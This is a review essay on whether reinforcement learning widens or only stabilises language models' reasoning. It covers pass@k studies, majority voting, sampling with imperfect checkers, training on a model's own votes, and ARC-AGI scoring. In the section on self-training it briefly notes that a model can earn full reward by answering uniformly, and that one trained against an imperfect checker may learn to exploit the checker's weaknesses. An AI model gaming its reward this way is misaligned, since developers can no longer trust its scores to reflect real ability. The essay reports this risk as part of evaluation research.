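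The same experiment tested a mixture of the two models, which replaced some of the untrained model's tokens with the trained model's choices. With Qwen3-4B, the mixture had a pass@1 of 19.0%, almost as high as the trained model's, and a pass@256 of 67.5%, higher than either model's. The 8B mixture showed the same pattern. So a model can become more reliable without losing its rare successes, and the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may be a side effect of how developers now train models.

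Verma's result for Qwen3-14B agrees with Yue and colleagues' but is much weaker evidence. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of only one problem out of 30 (20 solved before training, 19 after). Verma puts more weight on the ten problems that neither version solved. But 64 failures are compatible with a solve probability as high as 4.6%, so the model may have been able to solve some of those ten occasionally, even before training. Verma calls the finding "decisive for our stack" and cancelled a longer training run because of it, but accepts that 30 problems are too few to settle the general question.

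Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before this training, when it always chose its most likely next token, and got right afterwards. When they let the model from before this training try each problem 64 times with random sampling, it solved all 29 at least once.

These were easy cases, though. On average, the untrained model solved them in 23.5% of its attempts, so they were already in the range where training works best. The experiment is good evidence that short training mostly makes a model more dependable on such problems. It can't show what happens to problems the model solves once in a thousand attempts, because the sample seems to have contained hardly any.

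Du and colleagues also found that much of the early improvement came from the model learning to format answers it could already find. With another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they counted right answers in two ways. The strict count included only answers inside the marker that the checking program searched for, while the lenient count ignored the marker. Short training raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share of answers with the marker from 9% to 53%, but lenient accuracy changed much less.

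When Du and colleagues restarted training from an apparent plateau and continued for 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408. The marker can't explain this gain. They call it a modest genuine gain in reasoning, which seems right, but because it is a gain in pass@1, the model could have solved new problems or solved the same ones more often.

### The case that training adds ability

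The most direct reply to Yue and colleagues is to train for longer. Du and colleagues cite ProRL by Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), which claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Verma describes the recipe as a combination of more training steps, a wide variety of tasks and periodic resets of the reference model. Training often penalises a model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself, and replacing that copy with the current model lets it keep changing. Neither Verma nor Yue and colleagues tested this recipe, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer could eventually overtake the base model.

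In programming, a different training recipe produced the opposite of Yue and colleagues' result. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to models with 7 and 14 billion parameters that had been distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This raised pass@k on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench by about ten points at every k from 8 to 64. Yue and colleagues had also used LiveCodeBench to test a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which another team had trained further with reinforcement learning, and they found the usual crossover. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the crossover, unless the AceReason curves also cross beyond 64 attempts.

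The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the training that came before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), fine-tuning a model on worked solutions, the usual first step, greatly raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. Perhaps after fine-tuning the model could already solve most of the problems within its reach in 32 attempts, so reinforcement learning had little room to raise pass@32.

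*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) also includes results for models that started out very weak. The table shows that study's results for ordinary GRPO training alongside the AIME results.

| Model | Source | pass@1 before and after | pass@k before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | 19.8% → 28.3% | k = 256: 68.3% → 66.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | *What RL Brings to Reasoning* | 10.3% → 19.8% | k = 256: 61.6% → 61.4% |
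| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | *Boosting LLM Reasoning* | 14.8% → 14.8% | k = 64: 28.2% → 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | *Boosting LLM Reasoning* | 3.4% → 7.7% | k = 64: 4.6% → 15.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | *Boosting LLM Reasoning* | 0.0% → 3.2% | k = 64: 0.0% → 6.6% |

The models that had solved almost nothing even in many attempts gained the most at large k. Llama-3.2-3B, the most striking case, went from no successes in 64 attempts per problem to a few. It may have learned a skill from easier training problems and carried it over to harder ones. It may also have begun to write its answers in a form the checking program accepts, as Du and colleagues' model did, in which case its earlier score of zero understated its ability.

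#### Lucky guesses

A common objection to comparisons at large k is that a model can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 23% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 256 tries. An untrained model makes more different guesses than a trained one that keeps giving the same answer, so guessing could explain part of its advantage at large k.

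To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the working behind right answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On grade-school problems, the untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. On the AIME, it had one for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model had one for four of six. These checks suggest that luck was not the main cause, but the AIME samples are tiny. Yue and colleagues also found the crossover in programming, which is stronger evidence because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

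Du and colleagues also cite Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), who argue that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning. The two positions may be compatible, because training could make correct reasoning more common on problems the model can already solve without enabling it to solve many new ones.

#### When is an ability new?

No experiment can show that a base model would never solve a problem. Yue and colleagues point out that even random typing would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. It is therefore more useful to ask how rare success was before training. If training raised the probability of solving a problem from one in a billion to one in two, the model would technically have become more dependable, but for practical purposes it would have gained an ability.

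The experiments with 64 to 256 attempts can detect success rates down to roughly one in a hundred. They show that much of the gain from short training is on problems the model could already solve at least that often before training. ProRL's supporters and critics disagree about whether long training on many kinds of task can raise a success rate that starts at one in a billion. The stepping-stone argument gives at least one way it could.

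#### Distillation

Yue and colleagues agree that distillation can add ability. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, and its pass@k was clearly higher than its base model's at every k they tried. The no-signal argument predicts this, since the student doesn't need a success of its own to learn from.

The result weakens the broadest form of the ceiling view, because a small model had not reached the limit of what such a model can do. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of problem, because the student gained ability that the teacher already had, and distillation can't supply a solution to a problem that neither the teacher nor anyone else has solved.

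### Training on office tasks

In the Thinkingbox experiment, Li and colleagues used the sandbox to both train and test three Qwen models. Their main run raised Qwen3.8-27B's pass@1 from 51.70% to 60.78%, above the 58.31% they measured for GPT-6 Astra. The model trained on 187 tasks, none of which were among the 507 test tasks.

Li and colleagues chose those tasks with the no-signal problem in mind. They first had the model attempt each task in a larger collection several times and estimated how often it solved each one. They discarded tasks that it probably solved less than 8% of the time and tasks that it solved at least 90% of the time. During training, the model attempted each task eight times, and they replaced any group of eight attempts that all had the same result. The reward was the all-or-nothing verdict.

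The table gives pass@1 before and after training for this model and for a much smaller one, which trained on 157 tasks.

| Company | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 64.03% → 67.91% | 19.90% → 41.89% |
| Hotel booking | 53.41% → 62.69% | 4.71% → 15.38% |
| Car insurer | 47.85% → 56.45% | 0.70% → 4.70% |
| Bank helpdesk | 47.88% → 62.40% | 1.15% → 2.36% |
| Consultancy helpdesk | 45.69% → 54.51% | 2.33% → 3.37% |
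| All tasks | 51.70% → 60.78% | 5.65% → 13.33% |

The smaller model gained 22 points at the shop, where it had already succeeded in a fifth of its runs, and about one point at each of the helpdesks, where it had almost always failed. This is close to what we would expect from the no-signal argument. Task selection probably widened the gap, because discarding the tasks that the model almost never solved would have removed most of the helpdesk tasks from its training.

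Greater dependability could account for the larger model's whole improvement. Before training, its average success rate was 54% on the 415 tasks that it solved in some runs but not others. Raising that average to 65% and changing nothing else would produce the observed overall rate of 60.78%. Solving some of the 54 tasks that it had never solved could also produce that rate.

Pass^20 and pass@20 scores for the trained model would help to separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues' table of repeated-run results covers only models they had not trained. Without the trained model's scores, it is uncertain even whether training made it more dependable, because the average doesn't show how many tasks it now solves every time.

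Li and colleagues also report results for the best checkpoint of each run, which is the saved version of the model that performed best. If they chose it by its score on the test tasks, the gain is slightly inflated. A nine-point gain is still well outside the margin of error for the whole test, but the larger model's four-point gain at the shop is not.

### Does training carry over to a new kind of task?

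Li and colleagues kept the training and test tasks separate, so the model couldn't pass by remembering an answer. But the test tasks have the same format as the training tasks, so they aren't a new family of tasks. The gains show that practice on some office tasks helps with others of the same general form, which both the refinement view and local reliability predict.

Mathematics experiments often have the same limitation. Yue and colleagues trained on olympiad-level problems and called another mathematics benchmark, MATH500, their out-of-domain test. Its problems come from a different source, but a model that does well on them may only have become better at mathematics.

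Du and colleagues also tested their short training on other data sets. Again, the strict score and the use of the answer marker improved much more than the share of right answers. A formatting habit can carry over widely and look like a general improvement, so an experiment on transfer has to count right answers regardless of format.

Training can also damage related abilities. Verma trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics by adjusting all its weights, then tested it on AIME problems in its thinking mode, in which it writes long working before it answers. Its score fell from 45.8% to 22.2%, even though the AIME is also a mathematics test, and the drop held up over several repeated evaluations. A run that left the original weights alone and trained a small add-on scored 46.7%, about the same as before. But Verma acknowledges that the runs differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't establish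 that adjusting all the weights caused the drop.

The best argument that the gains from reinforcement learning transfer widely is that training may teach habits that help with almost any problem. The trained models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* seem to have learned when to stop and reconsider, not just to do so more often. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning may make a model better at recognizing when its reasoning has gone wrong. If so, the benefit should extend beyond mathematics, since a model that notices a mistake in a proof might also notice one in an unfamiliar game. This is a hypothesis, and the experiment behind it used only mathematics problems.

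*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, by contrast, found that training on small artificial tasks helped only modestly with tasks that needed other skills. This experiment comes closest to testing transfer to a new family of tasks, but it did not show whether the trained model's repeated runs agreed more often on the unfamiliar tasks.

None of these experiments measured pass^k before and after training on a task family held out of training. Researchers could do a modest version of this with Thinkingbox by training a model on tasks from four of the companies and then running it twenty times on each task from the fifth. They could then compare how many tasks it solved always, sometimes and never with the counts from before training.

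### From small open models to the frontier

Nearly all the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Kimi-K3 has 2.8 trillion, of which it uses 104 billion at a time. A larger model with broader pretraining will solve more tasks at least occasionally, so reinforcement learning will have a signal on more tasks. Large companies can also run far more training steps, and they can commission intermediate tasks or generate them automatically. The small experiments therefore probably understate what frontier training can add.

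The no-signal argument applies to models of any size. Frontier models differ in which tasks they have a near-zero probability of solving, but outsiders can't measure which tasks those are. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the base models behind their products or the tasks they train on, so outsiders can't repeat Yue and colleagues' comparison on Astra or Opus 5, or tell which benchmarks resemble the training tasks.

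Released models provide limited evidence. From GPT-5.4 to Astra, OpenAI's models became more consistent in both success and failure on Thinkingbox, and Yue and colleagues saw the same change in small models after reinforcement learning. But Astra may have a different base model, and successive Kimi and Claude Opus models left fewer tasks unsolved as they became more consistent. If reinforcement learning did reduce the range of tasks the Kimi and Claude Opus models could solve, other improvements more than offset the loss.

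In Li and colleagues' third training run, Qwen3.6-27B's score rose from 32.94% to 53.17% after it practised on 168 tasks similar to those in the test. Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 51.70% without any training in the sandbox. Someone who saw only the 53.17% and the 51.70% could not tell which model had improved in general and which had prepared for this kind of work.

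## Experiments that spend more computation on each problem

A developer can also leave the trained model as it is and spend more computation on each problem. The system can collect many answers and return the most common one, generate many attempts and submit one that a checker accepts, or let the model reason for longer in a single attempt. Each of these methods can make occasional success dependable, but under different conditions.

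### Majority voting

Voting can be used without knowing the right answer. Suppose a model votes 25 times, independently, on a question with two possible answers. If its solve probability is 0.6, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. If its solve probability is 0.4, the majority will be right only about 15% of the time, so voting does worse than a single answer. With 101 votes, the figures are about 98% and 2%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that as the number of votes grows, accuracy on a question approaches 1 if the solve probability is above one half and 0 if it is below.

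Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right one wins a vote if it is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and its other answers are split equally among six wrong ones, the right answer wins a vote among 25 attempts about 95% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a solve probability of 0.3 can be enough if the errors are spread across many answers. But if a model has a solve probability of 0.3 and gives the same wrong answer 35% of the time, adding votes makes the right answer less likely to win.

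The same guide reports that 40 votes raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, an older Google model, on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%. It also says that accuracy keeps improving with more votes, which is not true in general. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that accuracy over a whole test could rise and then fall as votes were added, because extra votes helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. Accuracy on the easy questions can stop improving after a few votes, while accuracy on questions just on the wrong side of the threshold keeps falling.

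Voting among a model's answers can raise its average score while making it less likely to answer most questions correctly. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) collected 64 answers per question from each of two small models on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 34.2% to 36.9% and Llama-3-8B's from 27.3% to 31.3%. But it lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages rose because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points. Agreement between the votes was also a poor guide to which answers to trust. On the questions where the votes agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

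Neither of those models is a reasoning model. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, two wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Wrong answers also matched more often with reasoning in the other nine comparisons, which makes them harder to outvote. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average across the ten comparisons. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the errors made with a single attempt, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

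Weighting the votes by the model's confidence did not help. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none beat a plain vote once he had corrected for the number of comparisons.

No method of choosing among a model's answers can succeed if none of them is right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 problems from recent mathematics contests. A vote over 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was present only 43% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing would have left most of those errors uncorrected.

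Ma and Zhang then looked for evidence that could overturn a wrong vote. Eight more rounds of reasoning by the same model rarely produced a different consensus. Having the model write eight programs worked better. When at least six agreed on an answer that differed from the vote, switching to that answer corrected about 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Asking a stronger model also helped the weaker ones, but no combination was clearly better than using the stronger model alone.

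Polling different models has limited benefit because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5% alone. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Many attempts and a checker

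With a perfect checker, a system needs only one correct attempt. A model that solves a task once in a hundred attempts will solve it at least once in 460 attempts about 99% of the time, and the checker will pick out the correct attempt. The system's success rate is then pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct.

Most checkers sometimes accept wrong answers. Suppose the same model makes 1,000 attempts, of which about 10 are right and 990 are wrong. If the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones, it accepts about 10 of each, so the system has an even chance of submitting a wrong answer. Another 1,000 attempts would add about 10 more of each and leave the odds unchanged.

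Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Let p be the solve probability, τ the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the system picks at random from the accepted attempts, its chance of success after N attempts is

τp/s × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = τp + f(1 − p).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and it doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The product therefore rises toward the first factor, which is its ceiling. The table gives this ceiling for a checker that accepts every right answer.

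| Solve probability | 10% of wrong answers accepted | 1% accepted | 0.1% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The checker has to be most accurate on the tasks where the model most needs the extra attempts. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, reaching 99% reliability requires a checker that accepts only about one in 10,000 wrong answers.

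This ceiling does not apply to problems with an exact check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts no invalid proof of the statement it receives, so f is zero. If it rejects some valid proofs, for example by running out of time, the system needs more attempts but loses no accuracy. Code with a full set of tests comes close to having an exact check. A legal opinion or a business plan has no such check, so a model or a person has to judge it.

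#### What repeated sampling achieved in 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The researchers checked the attempts by running each project's unit tests, which compare the code's results with the expected ones.

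Without such a check, the extra attempts helped very little. Llama-3-8B found the right answer at least once in 100 attempts for 82.9% of problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH, and at least once in 10,000 attempts for 98.4%. Over the same range, choosing an answer by voting or with a model trained to score answers raised accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

More attempts did not always find a solution. Over 10,000 attempts at each competitive programming problem, the share that Gemma-2B solved at least once rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, but the eight Pythia models solved none. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen less code in training.

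The 56% on SWE-bench Lite is a best case, because the same tests chose the solution and graded it. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests of two programming benchmarks to choose among a model's programs, then graded the programs that passed with much more thorough tests. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Many of these models would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

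Stroebl and colleagues also counted the harm done by accepting wrong programs. Even when they ignored the cost of computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be harder, so a program that passes only after many failures is more likely to have passed by mistake. When a bug did much more harm than a correct program did good, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

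#### Checkers that share the model's mistakes

Language models can be used to check answers that no program can test. Iyengar analysed how eight such judges rated answers by Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of the right answers but also 51% of the wrong ones. Asking more judges did not help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the success rate by 4.8 points when the system had 64 attempts to choose from.

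A better model can also make a fixed checker less accurate, so a checker that is good enough for one generation of models may need replacing for the next. On one set of short programming tasks, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues, who measured how many accepted programs were wrong, because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs.

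Most of these results come from older models, and newer ones would solve many of the same problems on the first attempt. The formula applies to any model, but nobody outside the companies knows how often the checkers in their current products accept wrong answers.

### Longer reasoning in one attempt

A longer chain of thought gives a model room to test an idea, find that it fails and go back. The model can also abandon a right answer or follow a distraction. The extra steps make it more dependable if they correct more errors than they introduce.

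Althoubi found that switching reasoning on helps a great deal in mathematics. Extending it further does not always help. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. The researchers had to build these tasks themselves because accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so the experiment can't show how common the effect is in ordinary use.

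#### Are the remaining errors random or systematic?

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error varies from run to run, which voting can reduce, and how much recurs every time. They took at least 30 samples from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on each science question, coding task and safety question. They split the error into bias (how far the model's average answer is from the right one) and variance (how much its answers differ between runs). Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance.

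For a task that a system either passes or fails, the expected squared error is 1 − p, of which p(1 − p) is variance. The three hypothetical systems with a pass@1 of 60% would therefore differ widely in error-incoherence. It is 60% for A, which has the same solve probability on every task; zero for B, which always solves some tasks and never solves the rest; and 12.5% for C, which mixes the two patterns.

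Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer and on coding tasks where they took more actions. This may be partly because models reason longer about harder questions. But among runs on the same question, those longer than the median also had more variance in their errors than shorter ones, though the two groups were about equally accurate.

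This doesn't establish that longer reasoning makes errors more random, because the model itself set the length of each run and may write more when it is switching between answers. When the researchers set larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. That result is better evidence about what a user would get from a larger budget.

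Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike is compatible with the link between long reasoning and variance. He compared reasoning with no reasoning and looked only at wrong answers, while error-incoherence also counts variation between right and wrong ones. A model that gives the right answer half the time and one particular wrong answer the other half has an error-incoherence of 50%, even though its wrong answers are always the same.

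Hägele and colleagues also averaged the probabilities from up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same.

Among the Qwen3 models, the larger models' errors were less random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, errors tended to become more random with size, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect advanced systems to fail unpredictably on difficult tasks. On the office tasks in Thinkingbox, by contrast, most of the failures of two newer models, Astra and Opus 5, were on tasks they never solved, so variance could make up at most about 30% of Astra's measured error and 38% of Opus 5's. More attempts of the same kind would do little for most of those failures.

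### Where the gains level off and what they cost

The share of problems solved at least once keeps rising over thousands of attempts, but each further gain needs many more attempts than the last. The gains from voting level off much sooner, after about 100 samples in experiments by Brown and colleagues. A system with an imperfect checker also levels off, at a limit set by the wrong answers the checker accepts.

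The cost per solved task rises steeply even with a good check. Brown and colleagues price each DeepSeek-Coder-V2 attempt on SWE-bench Lite at $0.0072. At that price, attempting the 300 issues would have cost the following amounts.

| Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost | Cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | $2.16 | $0.05 |
| 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| 250 | 56% | $540 | $3.21 |

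Going from 5 attempts to 250 costs about $6.70 for each additional issue solved. But five attempts by the cheaper model solved more issues than single attempts by GPT-4o, at less than a quarter of the price per solved issue. GPT-4o solved 24% of the issues at $0.54 per solved issue. These are 2024 prices and exclude the cost of writing the tests.

Longer reasoning can also become expensive without becoming more accurate. In mid-2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reported that o3 at its high setting scored 60.8% on the first set of ARC puzzles, at $0.50 per puzzle. The more expensive o3-pro scored 59.3% at $4.16. Each solved puzzle therefore cost about $7 with o3-pro, compared with $0.82 with o3. The preview version of o3 had scored 75.7% at $200, or about $264 per solved puzzle. The models differed as well as the amount of computation,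 so the list can't show what more reasoning would have done for any one of them, but it does show why scores should be compared alongside their costs.

### Training a model on its own answers

Generating 64 answers to every question is wasteful if the model can learn to give the most common answer on its first attempt. In 2025, *TTRL* and *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* proposed using the majority answer as a training label. The model answers each problem many times, and reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that agree with the majority. This method needs no answers from humans, so a developer could apply it to problems that nobody has solved.

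Training could push the model towards always giving its most common answer, which is the answer a very large vote would select. On a question with two possible answers, a solve probability of 0.6 would rise towards 1 and one of 0.4 would fall towards 0. The model would then be consistent on both questions but dependable only on the first, because it would almost always get the second wrong. The model can also earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it is right.

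The first results for TTRL were better than this suggests. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that it raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, measured by a vote over 64 answers. The trained model's single answers were also more accurate on average than the original model's vote, so training had done more than make the model copy the winning answers.

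Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the way each training step adds up the adjustments from a whole batch of problems. A problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while the right labels push in a shared direction and their effects accumulate. In the first batch for one Qwen model, the vote was wrong on 76 problems, but the researchers estimate that the combined adjustment still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

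Errors don't cancel out if they have something in common. Wilson and colleagues found that reversing up to 30% of the true labels at random did not change the direction of training, but reversing the same share by a rule that favoured one kind of response did. A misconception that affects many problems would act like such a rule, and training on the model's votes would reinforce it. Even without such a misconception, a model trained on true labels ended up performing better than one trained on votes.

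The gains also tend not to last. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained models on several signals that come from the model alone, including votes and confidence. Performance rose and then fell with every method, and how soon it fell depended mainly on the starting model. They argue that all these signals strengthen preferences the model already has, which helps only if its confident answers are usually right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar result for long training on votes, except when a model specialised in mathematics was trained on mathematics.

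He et al. found that small training sets were safer, because models trained on them did not collapse even when the initial votes were all wrong. The method can therefore still be used to briefly adjust a model to a particular set of problems.

A developer would want to know in advance whether a model's votes are good enough to train on. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two sources of error in the labels those votes produce. One is a small sample, and taking more votes reduces the error from it. The other is a majority that would be wrong however many votes the model cast, which they conclude generally can't be detected without outside supervision.

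Checked answers can provide that supervision. If the check is exact, training on the attempts that pass is ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the model can't learn from a problem until an attempt succeeds. An imperfect check also rewards some wrong attempts, and Stroebl and colleagues warn that the model may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses.

He and colleagues also tried a reward based on problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. In Countdown, finding the right combination of numbers is hard, but anyone can check an answer by doing the arithmetic. Models trained with this kind of reward kept improving without the later collapse, although the researchers call the evidence preliminary. The method still depends on someone knowing how to check the answer. On a new kind of problem without such a check, the model can learn only from its own majority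 answer, which is least trustworthy where the model usually fails.

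## Tests made of unfamiliar puzzles and games

Companies train their models on mathematics, programming and office work, so a high score on tests of these may reflect practice. The three ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how a solver does without practice. Each puzzle or game has its own rule that the solver must discover, and ARC Prize keeps the puzzles and games it uses for official scores private.

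### Grids, then games

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might make objects drop to the bottom or delete everything except the largest shape. The solver has to infer the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but rules that take more steps to work out. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on the third test.

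ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, 25 of them public. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation called it the first major change of format since 2019. The board is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introductory one. Players can restart a level at any time. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a restart counts as an action and never takes them back to an earlier level.

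*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes the rule of ft09, one of the public games. The board has plain coloured tiles and some small patterned ones. Each pattern shows which neighbouring tiles must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. For example, if the reference colour is red and a pattern requires a match above and a difference to the left, the player must make the tile above red and the tile to the left any other colour.

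A new player has to discover all of this, starting with the fact that an action can change a tile's colour. The player then has to suspect that the patterns are instructions rather than decoration, guess how to read them, and test the guess by arranging the tiles around a pattern. Later levels add controls that change several tiles together, so a move that satisfies one pattern may break another, and the player has to plan ahead.

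Guessing has almost no chance of solving any but the smallest boards. For example, twenty tiles with two possible colours each have more than a million arrangements. ARC Prize also had automated players press buttons at random for up to a million steps, to check that random play would not solve the levels after the introduction.

### Three climbs from near zero

For years, language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% on a private set of 100 puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet guessed in ARC Prize's report on o3 that the model might score below 30% on the newer ARC-AGI-2, even with heavy computation. eWeek lists early ARC-AGI-2 scores of 0.0% for Claude 3.7, 0.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

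Scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. Between those dates, ARC Prize verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro to refine its answers.

ARC-AGI-3 put scores back near zero in March 2026, but they recovered within six months. These are results on private games in ARC Prize's standard harness:

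| Month in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

### How the score exaggerates a leap

ARC Prize scores each completed level by comparing the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1, h/a)²

Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for any length of time between them. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. In an official run it would score nothing, because ARC Prize planned to stop an agent at five times the human baseline. Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level is worth 1/21 of the score and the last 6/21.

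These rules can make steady progress look like no progress and then like a leap. Suppose each new model completes one more level of a six-level game than the model before it, and also wastes fewer moves:

| Model | Levels completed | Actions compared with the baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 times as many | 0.9% |
| Second | 3 | 3 times as many | 3.2% |
| Third | 4 | twice as many | 11.9% |
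| Fourth | 5 | 1.5 times as many | 31.7% |
| Fifth | 6 | the same number | 100% |

Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that the first two models had learned nothing and that the fifth had made a breakthrough. Progress is similarly hard to see in real scores. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that the pieces in a game called ar25 move as mirror images of each other and cleared the first level, but it scored only 0.15% on the game.

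But the scoring can't explain the whole rise. Astra averaged 62.7% over all the private games, and even an agent that wastes no moves has to finish between four and five levels of a six-level game to score that much. ARC Prize observed that frontier models that understand a game mostly play it about as efficiently as people do, so squaring probably matters less than the formula suggests. Most of the rise therefore probably came from levels that earlier models had not finished.

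### Which humans?

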